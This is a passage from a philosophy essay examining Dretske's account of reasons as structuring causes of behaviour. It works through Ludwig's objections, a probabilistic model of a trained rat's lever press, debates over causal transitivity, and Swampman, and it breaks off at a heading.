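Richardson argues that an animal can have a state with a meaning even if it could never use that state. He is replying to a possible objection that a state on standby still gets its meaning from the role it might later have in behaviour. In his first example, an early mammal has seen a pterodactyl glide overhead several times, and its brain stabilises an indicator of that shape. A few minutes later, a tyrannosaur eats the last pterodactyl on earth. In his second example, a sloth comes to recognise tree frogs, although they are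 of no use or danger to it.

This solves the timing problem. It also avoids Ludwig's argument as stated, because the new definition doesn't mention causing a movement. But Ludwig's simpler point still applies when learning connects the state with a movement. Suppose that the kitten Zoey has two states that respond equally well to the sound of food, and that only one of them has a standby function. If she gets food whenever she runs in response to the sound, it is hard to see why the reward should favour one state over the other. Richardson says that more sophisticated systems in the brain are "interested" in whether a state already has a job. But the loss of unused synapses shows only that the brain keeps connections that carry signals, which is a matter of what those connections have indicated.

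Standby functions also make meaning very common. Richardson concludes that all indicators in the nervous system start out with a standby function. This isn't as bad as finding meaning in tree rings, but it brings the account closer to the second half of Ludwig's dilemma. It also gives up much of Dretske's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer, since the sloth's state doesn't guide any behavior.

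### Meaning as a pointer

Dretske gave a different reply in 1991, when he commented on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper at a conference. He granted that meaning isn't one of the properties that caused the wiring, but said it is still relevant to the explanation because it points to the properties that did.

We often explain things this way. A doctor who tells a patient that the mark on his arm is a mosquito bite has told him what caused it, because a mark counts as a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. But the mark's being a mosquito bite didn't cause the mark. Similarly, on Dretske's theory, saying that C means the light is on implies that C once indicated the light and came to control a movement for that reason.

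Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, defends a reading of Dretske that ties meaning still more closely to wiring. He imagines someone with an internal state that responds to cows and sometimes, by mistake, to horses. In the past, acting on this state succeeded because of cows, not horses. As a result, the state came to mean "cow" and to send the person for a milking stool rather than a saddle. Rupert says that gaining the meaning just is the process of becoming connected with this behaviour, so he counts the meaning as a structuring cause.

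That seems to go further than the example allows. If gaining the meaning and gaining the connection are one process, neither can explain the other. The process occurred because the state responded to cows and acting on it succeeded when a cow was there. The meaning is then good evidence of how the person's brain came to be wired, as Dretske's reply requires, but it doesn't follow that the meaning helped cause that wiring.

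Ludwig finds the reply implausible, and asks why we should mention meaning instead of C's past correlations if all meaning does is point to them. Dretske has a good answer. Hardly anyone knows what Fred's brain states were correlated with when he was young, but we can often tell that he thinks there is a beer in the fridge. Similarly, people used the word "bite" before anyone had studied what a mosquito does to the skin.

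Ludwig's other criticism is more damaging. If meaning only points to causes, then reasons aren't structuring causes, and their content isn't causally relevant to behaviour. Dretske would reject any theory of meaning with that result, so his own theory fails by his standard if the pointer reply is his best.

### Coins and vending machines

Dretske's comparison of beliefs to money seems at first to serve him better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) takes its version from a paper he published in 1998, the year *Minds, machines, and money* appeared. In that version, when Gus puts a quarter into a vending machine, it responds just as it would to a decent counterfeit.

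The coin's value matters more if we ask why the machine works as it does. Vending machine builders rely on the fact that nearly all objects with the physical features of a quarter are quarters. They want to collect money, so they make a machine that responds to those features. If some other disc had been money instead, they would have made the machine respond to that disc. So the value of coins helps explain why the machine releases a can when Gus puts one in, although nothing inside the machine detects value.

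The comparison fits Dretske's account of the rat well in one respect, since the explanation in each case applies to mistakes as well as successes. If Gus uses a counterfeit, the machine still releases a can, because other objects of that shape and weight were worth something. If a reflection sets off C this afternoon, the rat still presses, because C used to occur when the light was on.

But quarters had their value before anyone built the machine, whereas C didn't yet mean anything when the training began. C was correlated with the light, and this correlation is what corresponds to the coin's value. So the comparison supports the view that facts outside the head can explain how a mechanism came to work as it does, but the relevant fact about the rat is what C indicated, not what it means. The machine's builders also relied on their knowledge of what quarters were worth. Nobody wired the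 rat's brain using similar knowledge about the light, so if facts about the light shaped its wiring, they must have done so in some other way.

### The neural history of the wiring

The other way was presumably through the rat's nerve cells, which raises a problem that Ludwig traces to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim had also discussed Dretske in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, a chapter in the same 1991 volume as Horgan's. He describes Dretske as agreeing with Donald Davidson that reasons justify what we do by causing it.

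The wiring has a neural history as well as a psychological one. A biologist can describe each step of learning in the mollusc *Aplysia* in terms of activity in cells, and so explain how the animal came to have its present connections without mentioning what touched its siphon. The same should be possible for the rat. Dretske had hoped to leave triggering causes to biology and keep structuring causes for psychology. If biologists can also supply the structuring causes, this division doesn't stop the two kinds of explanation from competing.

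This worry applies to past correlation as much as to meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even while an animal is learning, its brain states seem to be sensitive only to local features of one another. These features would screen off what happens outside the brain. Once we know exactly which of the rat's brain cells were active and when, learning that the light was on tells us nothing more about how the rat's neural connections will change.

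It adds that Dretske might answer that the rat's brain would have acquired different connections if food had come only when the light was off. Whether that makes the light causally relevant depends on whether such counterfactual facts are enough for causal relevance in general, which is disputed.

There is also a simpler answer, at least for the light. The light was one of the causes of the activity in the rat's cells, so the two don't compete as explanations. It made C occur, and the experimenter had arranged for pressing to bring food only when the light was on. Describing only the cells wouldn't explain why C's activity and the reward had coincided so often. Ludwig says only that we shouldn't accept two explanations of the same thing if each is complete and independent of the other, and these two aren't independent.

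A similar answer is harder to find for meaning. Ludwig illustrates two compatible explanations with a computer that doesn't sink through a desk. We can say that the desk is solid, or describe the electrostatic forces where the two surfaces meet. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure accounts for both its solidity and the forces. But on Dretske's theory, what C means depends on the rat's past surroundings as well as the microstructure of its brain. And unlike the light, that meaning wasn't there to cause anything while the first connections were forming.

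### Correlations and coincidences

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) reject even the best candidate so far for explaining the wiring, which is that C indicated the light. They first argue that if facts about meaning were structuring causes, Dretske would have to distinguish meanings much more finely than seems natural. Even then, they argue, facts about meaning wouldn't be the structuring causes, because facts about the information a state carries are better candidates. Those facts are part of what gives a state its meaning, but they are not the same as its having that meaning. Up to this point Hofmann and Schulte largely agree with Ludwig. Finally, they replace facts about information with facts of co-instantiation, which are facts about two conditions actually occurring together.

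The rat example shows why someone might take this last step. Suppose C occurs forty-nine times in fifty trials with the light on and once because of a reflection. Unless the background conditions rule out reflections, C doesn't indicate the light in the strict sense, but the rat will surely learn to press anyway. Or suppose C actually responds to a faint hum that, by chance, accompanied the light in every trial. C then carries no information about the light, but the rat ends up with the same connections. The changes in its nerve cells seem to depend on what happened in those fifty trials, not on whether any law or reliable mechanism lay behind it.

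Dretske could reply that reliability explains why the trials went as they did. If a loaded die lands on six forty times in a row, the particular throws decide who wins the money, but the loading explains why the throws came out that way. Likewise, C and the light occurred together so regularly because the rat's eyes and brain make C a reliable sign of light. This seems to me a fair reason to keep indication in the explanation, as what explains the coincidences. It isn't a reason to keep meaning, which arises later, from the wiring, and so can't explain why C and the light had occurred together.

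### What this leaves of the single lever press

These critics have argued that C's meaning doesn't explain the wiring, but they haven't shown that the wiring's history doesn't explain a particular action by the rat. Horgan's complaint was about whether that history explains particular actions, and one can side with Dretske on this while agreeing with Ludwig about meaning. One could then say that the rat pressed at three o'clock partly because C had so often occurred with the light when pressing brought food.

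C has its meaning before the press at three o'clock, so Ludwig's point about timing doesn't rule out citing that meaning to explain the press. But it isn't clear what citing it would add. Saying that C has the function of indicating the light means that C used to indicate the light and came to control a movement as a result. Anyone who knows about the training and the wiring already knows this, and for everyone else the rat's reason is a convenient summary of both.

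That may adequately explain why we cite reasons, but Dretske wanted more. If that account is right, someone who knew all the relevant correlations in Fred's past, and how they had shaped his brain, could explain why he went to the kitchen without mentioning his belief about beer.

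## Whether the cause of a disposition also explains its exercise

Dretske's critics can accept that past correlation explains the rat's wiring and still say that explaining how an animal came to have a disposition doesn't by itself explain any exercise of it. A pane of glass is a simpler case to start with, because it has dispositions but no beliefs or meanings.

### What made the glass brittle

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that "Why did the glass break?" has two kinds of answer. We can answer that a stone hit it, which is the event that caused the breaking. We can also answer that the glass was brittle, which means, roughly, that it would fly into pieces if something struck it sharply. This general statement doesn't report an event, but it explains the breaking because the blow and the breaking fit it.

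Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the way that brittleness explains why a glass breaks. If a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity, he need not have felt a pang of vanity first. He is the sort of man who boasts whenever he sees a chance of being admired, and meeting the stranger was such a chance. Some philosophers reject Ryle's claim that a disposition is not a cause, but both sides can accept that it is part of the explanation.

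The trained rat fits this pattern. According to *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, it seems natural to regard the result of simple conditioning as an acquired disposition. The light corresponds to the stone, and the rat's tendency to press corresponds to the brittleness. Ryle's example includes nothing that corresponds to the training, so we have to add a cause of the brittleness. Suppose the factory cooled the pane too quickly and left stresses in it. Does the cooling explain why the pane broke years later?

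If the hail would have broken any ordinary pane, it would be odd to mention the factory when explaining why this one broke. But suppose hail hits twelve panes equally hard and breaks only the one that the factory cooled too quickly. The rapid cooling explains why that pane was brittle, and it is also a good explanation of why it broke.

A later passage in Ryle's book seems to favour the critics. A man digging in a ditch says he is looking for the larvae of a certain insect. He wants to find out what they are parasitic on so that he can test a hypothesis in ecology. Each answer gives a more general reason, not an earlier event. Ryle says that asking what first aroused the man's interest would be a quite different question.

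Ryle seems right about motives. The man's boyhood summer of collecting beetles isn't his motive for digging, but it may still be one of the causes of his being in the ditch. Dretske holds both that a learning history helps cause the act and that we refer to this history when we give the agent's reasons. Ryle's example counts against only the claim about reasons.

### A small model of the rat

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, describes a way of testing claims about the causes of single events. We represent each factor by a variable and write an equation for how it depends on the others. Then we change one variable and work out what would have happened. The rat needs four variables, each of which is 1 or 0:

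- L = 1 if the rat has had the training.
- W = 1 if the connection from C to the paw movement is present.
- T = 1 if the light is on.
- M = 1 if the rat presses the lever.

To keep things simple, let W = L, so that every trained rat has the connection and no other rat does. Hitchcock's own equations leave nothing to chance, but even a well-trained rat sometimes fails to press, so M needs probabilities. These figures are invented:

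P(M = 1 | W = 1, T = 1) = 0.90

P(M = 1 | W = 0, T = 1) = 0.05

Let the chance of a lever press also be 0.05 when the light is off, whatever the wiring. These presses occur when a rat wandering about the box happens to push the lever.

Suppose that on one trial the light is on and a trained rat presses. Without the training, W would have been 0 and the chance of a press on that trial would have been 0.05. The training raised it to 0.90. The chance would also have been 0.05 if the light had been off, so the light raised it by the same amount. Each makes this difference only when the other is present. We probably notice the light first because it is more recent than the training and changes from trial to trial, but these figures give no more reason to call the light a cause of the press than to call the training one.

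### When the wiring makes the history redundant

Another calculation with the same model seems to support the critics. This time we keep W at 1 and change only L. Since W = L rules out an untrained rat with the connection, we have to delete that equation and set W to 1 ourselves, as Hitchcock's method allows. The chance of a press in the light is now 0.90 whether L is 1 or 0. Once we know that the connection is present, knowing how it got there tells us nothing more about whether the rat will press. In a phrase that comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, W screens off L from M:

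P(M | W, L, T) = P(M | W, T)

The training raised the chance of this press from 0.05 to 0.90, but only through its effect on the wiring. Once we know the wiring, knowing about the training as well does not change our estimate of that chance.

Screening off does sometimes show that an apparent cause isn't one. People with stained teeth get lung cancer more often than others, but Hitchcock (2003) points out in *Of Humean Bondage* that nobody can avoid lung cancer by having their teeth whitened. Smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. If nothing else connects them, then once we know whether someone smokes, we learn nothing more about her risk from the colour of her teeth.

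But smoking comes before the stained teeth, whereas the rat's wiring comes after its training, and the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* sets out a theory of causation, derived from Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, on which a cause raises the probability of its effect and no earlier or simultaneous event screens it off from that effect. If a later event, such as the forming of a connection, screens off the cause, that doesn't disqualify it.

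Without this restriction, hardly anything would be a cause. Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, assume for simplicity that causes do not act across gaps in time, and note that the present state of the world then makes past facts irrelevant to what happens next. By the time the rat's paw starts to move, the state of its nerves already screens off the light from the press. So if being screened off by something later meant that the training wasn't a cause of the press, it would also rule out the light, which the critics certainly want to count as a cause.

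Screening off even helps Dretske somewhat. A first event can raise the probability of a second, and the second can raise the probability of a third, without the first raising the probability of the third. But Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved in *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity* (1983) that the first does raise the probability of the third if the second screens off the first from the third.

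The rat shows how this works. On trials with the light on, the difference that training makes to the chance of a press is

P(M | L) − P(M | not L) = [P(W | L) − P(W | not L)] × [P(M | W) − P(M | not W)].

If both factors on the right are positive, so is their product. In the simple model, the product is 1 × 0.85. We can also drop the assumption that W = L. Suppose training produces the wiring in only 80% of rats, and 10% of untrained rats acquire it in some other way. Training then raises the chance of a press by 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.6, which is still a large difference and still comes only through the wiring.

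The rat's history is a cause of the press, but the critics are right that anyone who knew the rat's wiring completely could work out the chance of a press in the light without knowing that history.

### Which question the history answers

An explanation often answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?", and the answer depends on what "that" is. The table lists three such questions about one press and shows how each factor helps answer them.

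| Question about the press | The light coming on | The present wiring | The learning history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why now rather than a minute ago? | Answers it, because the light was off a minute ago | No help, because it was the same a minute ago | No help, because it was virtually the same a minute ago |
| Why a press rather than a freeze? | No help, because the light could have come before either | Answers it, because C is connected with pressing | Answers it through the wiring, because pressing brought food |
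| Why this rat rather than its untrained littermate? | No help, because both rats saw the light | Answers it, because only this rat has the connection | Answers it through the wiring, because only this rat had the training |

To include the freeze in the model, we would have to give M a third value. A rat that had received shocks whenever the light was on might well freeze when it saw the light again, so we can't tell from the light alone which of the two to expect.

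The top row supports the critics' point about timing, which Dretske never denied. But the other two rows show that the learning history explains something about this press. If we ask why this rat pressed just now when its littermate in the next box sat still, we are asking about a single press, and the rat's training is a good answer.

If we can answer one of these questions by citing the rat's history, we can also answer it by citing its wiring. The history explains something that the wiring can't only when we ask why the rat has this wiring. But in practice, a visitor to the laboratory who is told that the rat's brain is wired to press may learn very little that she hadn't already guessed, and she may learn much more from hearing about the food.

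The table doesn't answer every question about the press. On one lit trial in ten, the trained rat doesn't press. The light, the wiring and the training can't explain why it pressed on this trial but not on the last one, because they were the same both times. Perhaps a noise in the corridor distracted the rat on the last trial, or it was chance. So a critic who wants an explanation of everything about a particular occasion won't get it from the trigger either.

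Whether the training explains the press also depends on what we compare it with. The training made a large difference to the press compared with no training. But if the experimenter used food pellets and could have produced the same connection with sugar water, the choice of pellets doesn't explain the press, even though it was part of the rat's learning history.

### The skier and the dog bite

The critics might accept that the training caused the wiring, and that the wiring was a cause of the press, but deny that the training was therefore a cause of the press. They could not consistently do this if causation were transitive, meaning that whenever a causes b and b causes c, a also causes c. David Lewis built transitivity into his theory of causation by counting one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of dependence connects them. Many philosophers now think this was a mistake.

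*Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* (Yablo 2000) quotes an example from Laurie Paul. Suzy falls while skiing and breaks her wrist. She can still type but can't write by hand, so the next day she types a philosophy paper, which a journal later publishes. The fall caused her to type the paper, and her typing it helped cause its publication. But it seems absurd to say that the fall caused the publication.

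Hitchcock uses a similar case to explain what goes wrong. A right-handed terrorist means to set off a bomb at noon. Shortly before noon, a dog bites his right hand, so he pushes the button with his left. Let D be 1 if the dog bites him and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 0 if he doesn't push the button, 1 if he pushes it with his right hand and 2 if he pushes it with his left. Then P = 1 + D, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2. The bite changes P from 1 to 2, and P makes a difference to the explosion, because the bomb wouldn't go off if P were 0. But changing P from 1 to 2 makes no difference. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition.

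Paul doesn't think that such cases refute transitivity. As Hitchcock reports her view, the bite caused the push to be left-handed, but the explosion was caused by its being a push of the button, so no single chain of causes ran from the bite to the explosion. McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, also attributes the problem in some of the well-known examples to a shift, though in context. We can see whether the rat's training is like the dog bite without choosing between these diagnoses.

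Causation isn't transitive in the original example, because the bite changed how the terrorist pushed the button, but he would have pushed it anyway. The untrained rat would probably not have pressed the lever at all. Hitchcock calls a case of causation ordinary if the last event depends on both earlier events and the middle event depends on the first. The rat's press is ordinary in this sense, apart from the element of chance. Dretske doesn't need to assume that causation is transitive, because the model shows directly that the training made a difference to the press.

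*Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, gives a condition under which causation, as the paper defines it, is transitive. The first event must be causally connected to the last only through the middle one. The rat's training meets this condition, since it affects the press only through the wiring. But the dog bite also affects the explosion only through the push, so the condition isn't enough on every definition of causation. It also helps that W has only two values, because if the training changes W at all, it changes it from 0 to 1, which is the change that makes a press likely.

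Learning can, however, resemble the dog bite. Suppose a rat already presses the lever with its right paw whenever the light comes on, and an experimenter retrains it to use its left. This afternoon it presses with its left paw and gets its food. The retraining explains why it used its left paw, but not why it pressed at all or why it got food, since it would have pressed and eaten anyway. So the cause of a disposition doesn't necessarily explain everything that results from exercising it. To tell what the retraining explains, we have to ask what the rat would have done without it.

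Another of Yablo's examples, from Hartry Field, works differently. Someone puts a bomb under Suzy's chair. She notices it and flees, and a doctor later finds her healthy. The bomb made her flee, and she was healthy later because she had fled, but the bomb did not make her healthy, because it also created the danger she escaped.

Learning can have this structure too. If an experimenter electrifies part of the floor, a rat may learn to keep to the walls and so go unhurt this afternoon. The electrified floor explains why the rat keeps to the walls, but not why it is unhurt, since nothing would have hurt it if the floor had been safe. Even here, the learning history explains what the rat does, and the explanation fails only for a later result of that behavior.

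The experimenter's training is a cause of this afternoon's press even if the rat would have learned to press anyway. Suppose that a night assistant would have trained the rat if the experimenter hadn't. The press then doesn't depend on the experimenter's training. Hitchcock discusses a similar case, in which a trainee assassin shoots a victim whom his supervisor would have shot if he had lost his nerve. He says the trainee's shot is a cause of the death because the victim would have lived if the trainee hadn't fired and the supervisor still hadn't either. Similarly, the rat would probably not have pressed if the experimenter hadn't trained it and the assistant still hadn't either.

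Ned Hall would describe this as a difference between two concepts of causation. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl report his suggestion that one is counterfactual dependence and the other is helping to produce the effect. He takes production, but not dependence, to be transitive. The ordinary press depends on the experimenter's training. When the night assistant is standing by, the press no longer depends on that training, but the training still helped to produce it.

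### Regularities and single presses

A critic might still suspect that this concerns only the regular link between C and M, not any single press. Hall and Paul illustrate the difference with "overexposure to the sun causes sunburn" and "Suzy's overexposure to the sun caused her sunburn". Hall thinks general claims like the first are generalisations about single events. He compares them to "hens lay eggs", which doesn't describe a special biological relation between a type of animal and a type of product.

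If he is right, "C causes M in this rat" describes the occasions on which a state of type C moves the rat's paw. It would then be rather surprising if the training explained why this general statement is true but had nothing to do with any of those occasions.

If a basketball coach picks only tall players, his choice explains why everyone on the team is tall, but it hasn't made anyone tall. A laboratory could similarly acquire a rat that presses when the light is on by testing a thousand rats and keeping one that already did so. That selection would explain why the rat in the box is one that presses, but not why that animal presses. Training is different because the experimenter changes how the same rat responds, and that change is still there when the light comes on this afternoon.

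Even so, a history that explains the tendency may not explain a particular press. Suppose the light comes on and, before C can have any effect, the trained rat slips and its paw lands on the lever. The training had made a press on that trial very likely, but it didn't cause this one. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, Glynn (2011) notes well-known examples of events that raise the probability of something without causing it, and of events that cause something without raising its probability.

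If accidents of this sort are as common after training as before it, they could account for as many as one in eighteen of the trained rat's presses in the light (0.05 out of 0.90). So the critics can fairly say that "it was trained to press" doesn't by itself explain a given press, because we also need to know that C caused the movement on that occasion. Dretske can agree, since on his view the rat's behaviour is C's causing M, and C doesn't cause M when the rat slips.

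### Causes and questions

Whether the training was among the causes of a particular press depends on whether C moved the paw that time and on what the rat would have done without the training, not on what anyone wanted to know. If Horgan's complaint is that a structuring cause can never be a cause of a single act, it is mistaken, as Dretske's car bomb example suggests.

Figdor's proposal in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* is also about causes, but the four-variable model has no variable for content, so we can't use it to tell whether she is right. Specifying more carefully which question about the press we are asking wouldn't help either.

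Other parts of the disagreement depend on which question is being asked. Hitchcock points out that the police may blame a forest fire on a lit cigarette while a meteorologist blames the drought, although both are real causes. Similarly, when Horgan asks why an agent did this particular thing on this occasion, he might mean why the agent did this rather than something else, or why the agent did it then rather than earlier. A learning history helps to explain the choice but not the timing.

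This doesn't show that Dretske and Horgan were merely talking past each other, because they also disagree about what people want to know when they ask for someone's reasons. Hall and Paul describe two people who agree about all the biochemistry of viruses but still argue over whether viruses are alive. Hall and Paul think such an argument may be worth having even when it turns out to be about words, because classifying things well matters for our explanations.

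Most people would say that Fred's reasons for going to the kitchen included both wanting a beer and having just heard that there was one left. If Dretske and Horgan agreed that the content of the news had no further causal role at nine o'clock, they could agree about everything that happened to Fred and still disagree about whether to call the news a reason or only a trigger.

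## Acts never learned and agents without a past

The rat is an easy case for Dretske because it has made the same movement for the same reward many times. But much of what people do for reasons is new to them. Suppose Fred's flatmate calls him a sponger. The next day Fred empties the last bottle of beer, refills it with cold tea and puts it back in the fridge. He does this because he wants revenge for what he thinks was an insult. Nobody ever rewarded Fred for putting tea in a beer bottle, so it isn't obvious how his learning history could help explain this act.

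### One belief and many acts

Ludwig argues from what he calls the plasticity of behaviour, using insults as his example. A timid person who believes that somebody has insulted him may do nothing. An angry one may return the insult or throw a punch, and a patient one may plot the other person's downfall. The reaction depends on the person's other beliefs, desires and habits, and these change, so he may react differently to the same insult next week. The list of possible reactions is open-ended, and no single movement on it is the one the belief causes.

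On Dretske's account, an internal state gets its content by coming to cause a bodily movement. Suppose Fred learned as a boy to shout when someone insulted him, and the state that came to cause the shouting is now his belief that someone has insulted him. What the state indicated while he was learning helps explain why it makes him shout, but not why it now leads him to make tea. According to Ludwig, the state's content is irrelevant to explaining this new behaviour, so Dretske's theory leaves out most of the behaviour that we use beliefs to explain.

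Describing the behaviour more broadly doesn't help. A belief about an insult can lead someone to shout, keep quiet or fill a bottle with tea, and these acts have little else in common. Ludwig's point therefore goes further than the fact that there are many ways to tie one's shoes. We could define a type of behaviour as "whatever that belief causes", but then we couldn't also say that C became that belief by coming to cause behaviour of that type, because we would have to know what C was about before we could say what learning had recruited it to do.

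Andrew Melnyk also complained that Dretske's account doesn't cover new behaviour. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he hadn't extended it that far but said that it could be done. He said that the sixth chapter of his 1988 book was about this.

### Beliefs that conditioning doesn't seem to explain

The difficulty applies to Fred's beliefs as well as his movements. Lockery and Stich argue that conditioning is a poor model of human belief, partly because people can have beliefs about things they can't reliably identify. In one of their examples, Fred believes that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond but doesn't know how to tell a diamond from a fake.

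Suppose he insures the ring for this reason. Dretske's account seems to require a state in Fred that indicated diamonds while he was learning. But whatever state occurs in him when he sees a diamond also occurs when he sees a good fake. A defender might say that Fred relies on a jeweller, who can tell the difference. That is plausible, but then Fred's state indicates that a jeweller called the stone a diamond, and Dretske has to explain how that state comes to be about the stone.

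Lockery and Stich also note that someone can believe one thing without believing another that is logically equivalent to it. Similarly, a pupil may believe that a triangle has three equal sides without realising that it has three equal angles. No triangle on a flat page has one without the other, so any state that indicates equal sides also indicates equal angles. A teacher who rewards the pupil only when the sides are equal also rewards him only when the angles are equal. It is hard to see how such rewards could produce a belief about the sides that isn't also about the angles.

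Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's model helps explain only the crudest beliefs. They still think it has value, since understanding how animals adapt their behaviour is worthwhile in itself. One could therefore accept Dretske's explanation of the rat and reject his explanation of Fred. Dretske can't answer this by saying that Fred simply has many more beliefs than the rat, because what each of Fred's beliefs makes him do depends on the others.

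### Acts that make sense only together

Fred's revenge also takes several steps. Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, argues that even if Dretske can explain individual pieces of behaviour, he still has to explain sequences of them. Some sequences are coherent, meaning that each step either helps bring about a goal or makes sense only if the agent will reach it.

Hilbert distinguishes two ways this can happen. In the first, chaining, the coherence comes from the fit between the animal's internal structure and that of its surroundings. For example, a rat presses a lever, the rattle of food sends it to the tray, and the smell makes it eat. The rat needs no plan, because each step produces the trigger for the next. Dretske could explain each connection separately by what happened when the rat made that movement in the past.

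Chaining doesn't explain every coherent sequence. Suppose that on Thursday, before his flatmate has touched the bottle, Fred invites a friend round for Friday evening to watch the flatmate drink from it. Inviting the friend doesn't help get the flatmate to drink the tea, and nothing about a capped bottle in a fridge triggers the invitation. It makes sense only because Fred expects the trick to work. To explain it, we have to mention the flatmate drinking the tea, which hasn't happened yet and may never happen, and we can do so only by saying what Fred believes and wants.

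### Recruiting a state for a role

Ludwig considers the reply, on Dretske's behalf, that learning may recruit C for a role in which its effects depend on Fred's other internal states. The belief about the insult keeps Fred quiet when he also fears quarrels, but it leads to the tea when he also wants revenge and believes that his flatmate will want a beer on Friday. His learning history would then explain why he is built so that C has this effect in combination with those other states, even if the combination has never occurred before.

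Ludwig answers that simple reinforcement can no longer be the model for how this happens. Food strengthened one connection in the rat, but a reward would now have to fit C for a role that depends on what both C and Fred's other states are about. Rewards act on an animal through stimuli at its body, whatever distant conditions its states indicate. Ludwig finds it puzzling how such a process could be sensitive to those conditions in the way the role requires.

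This answer is only partly convincing. Food also reached the rat through its mouth but still favoured the state that occurred with the light, because the experimenter had made food depend on the light. Rewards can therefore depend on distant conditions, at least when these occur together with nearby ones.

The number of combinations seems a more serious problem. Suppose that only twenty other beliefs and desires affect what Fred does about an insult, and that each is either present or absent. They can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Nobody has been insulted that many times, so if Fred has learned such a role, his learning must apply to combinations he has never met. Learning often carries over to new cases, as when a rat trained with a bright light also presses when the light is dim. But putting tea in a bottle doesn't resemble shouting the way a dim light resembles a bright one.

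The reply works better if Fred learned the parts separately. He learned long ago what insults are, how to make tea and what his flatmate does on Fridays. This history explains why he had the knowledge he needed for the trick. It explains much less well why he combined that knowledge as he did, since he would have had the same past even if he had thought of putting salt in the sugar bowl instead. To explain why he chose the tea, we need to know how he reasoned that day.

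### A new act under an old rule

Ruth Millikan's *A Bet With Peacocke* offers a different way to connect new behaviour with the past. It starts with identical twins, one of whom plays the violin and the other the clarinet. The violinist has callouses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the clarinettist has one on the right thumb. The same genes produced these callouses, but they protect different places. We can still describe them all in the same way, by saying that each protects the skin just beneath it. This description is relational, because it relates the callous to its surroundings without naming a particular finger. Under this description, a callous in a new place does what callouses have always done.

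Millikan holds that every truly adaptive response to something new fits some description of this kind. A honeybee's dance may direct other bees to a spot where no bee has ever found nectar. The dance is new, but it follows a rule that bees have used for many generations to relate a dance's shape to the location of nectar. That rule explains most of the cases in which dances led the bees' ancestors to food. Bees might also find nectar by luck, for instance because a strong wind blew them onto some flowers, but such accidents have no bearing on what the dance represents.

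Fred's act has no precedent if we describe it as filling a beer bottle with tea. But we can also describe it as doing what he believes will bring about what he wants, and people have always done that. Their ability to do it presumably helped them survive and have children, and this history helps explain why Fred can do it too. This avoids the problem with the million combinations, because a general rule doesn't need a separate history for each case.

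But most of this history isn't Fred's own. Millikan traces the explanation back at least to the evolution of the human capacity to form concepts, though she adds that we don't yet know much about how concepts normally develop. Fred learned the particular concepts himself, but he can use them in new ways largely because of his ancestors' history. Dretske's rat, by contrast, pressed because of its own past. If Fred's brother would have hit the flatmate, their common ancestry doesn't explain the difference. And the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want doesn't by itself explain why Fred chose tea over salt.

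Millikan also gives up Dretske's claim that reasons can be causes simply as reasons. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan says they can't, because having a certain history isn't an attribute with causal powers. On this view, explaining an act by its reasons means showing how it fits, or departs from, the way a system is supposed to work. We do the same when we say that a washing machine's door is locked because the machine hasn't finished spinning. Such an explanation points indirectly to some physical mechanism, but the door's purpose isn't one of the forces that hold it shut. Fred's revenge fits this pattern fairly well, though Dretske would object that the explanation no longer makes what Fred believed a cause of what he did.

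New acts therefore limit how much a learning history explains, but they don't show that reasons can exist without one. Fred had a past and drew on it when he made the tea. To find out whether he needed it, we have to imagine someone without a past.

### Someone five minutes old

Ludwig asks us to imagine being convinced that somebody had existed for exactly five minutes. If this person went to the window and opened it, we would still say that he wanted some fresh air. Ludwig thinks this is especially clear in one's own case. Someone who became convinced that he was five minutes old would be astonished, but he would hardly stop thinking that he had opened the window to get some air. On Dretske's account, neither explanation could be right, because learning has never recruited any of this person's internal states.

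Some philosophers think that nobody can have thoughts without a suitable history of contact with the world. Ludwig says we can adapt the example for them by making the person thirty years old if five minutes is too short. The example requires only that he didn't get his dispositions by having internal states recruited to cause movements.

Dretske could still object that the example begs the question by assuming that this person has beliefs. Ludwig replies that we find the example intelligible and can easily imagine citing the person's reasons, which is at least some evidence against Dretske's theory. But it isn't strong evidence. If beliefs consist partly in facts about the past, as water consists partly of hydrogen, we may be able to imagine them without those facts only because we haven't noticed the connection.

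### Swampman

The best-known person without a past is Swampman, from a story that Donald Davidson published in 1987 and that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes at length. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends and greet them in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

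Davidson thought there was a difference. Swampman, his replica, can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never encountered them or anything else. Davidson didn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it made or have any thoughts.

Many people feel that Swampman has thoughts, and *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use this intuition against theories that make content depend on history. Swampman has neither ancestors nor a learning history, so if he has thoughts, those theories are wrong. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was*, instead argue that the story ignores some of its own conditions, above all that Swampman comes into being suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. That may be a problem for the Swampman story, but it isn't obviously one for Ludwig's example, because his five-minute-old person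 need not be a copy of anyone.

To compare Swampman with the cases so far, suppose that lightning made a double of Fred this afternoon and the double is sitting in Fred's chair. At nine o'clock the flatmate mentions that one beer is left, and the double walks to the kitchen. The same nerve signals move his legs as would have moved Fred's. We would naturally say that he wanted a drink and had just heard about the beer.

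### Dretske's answer

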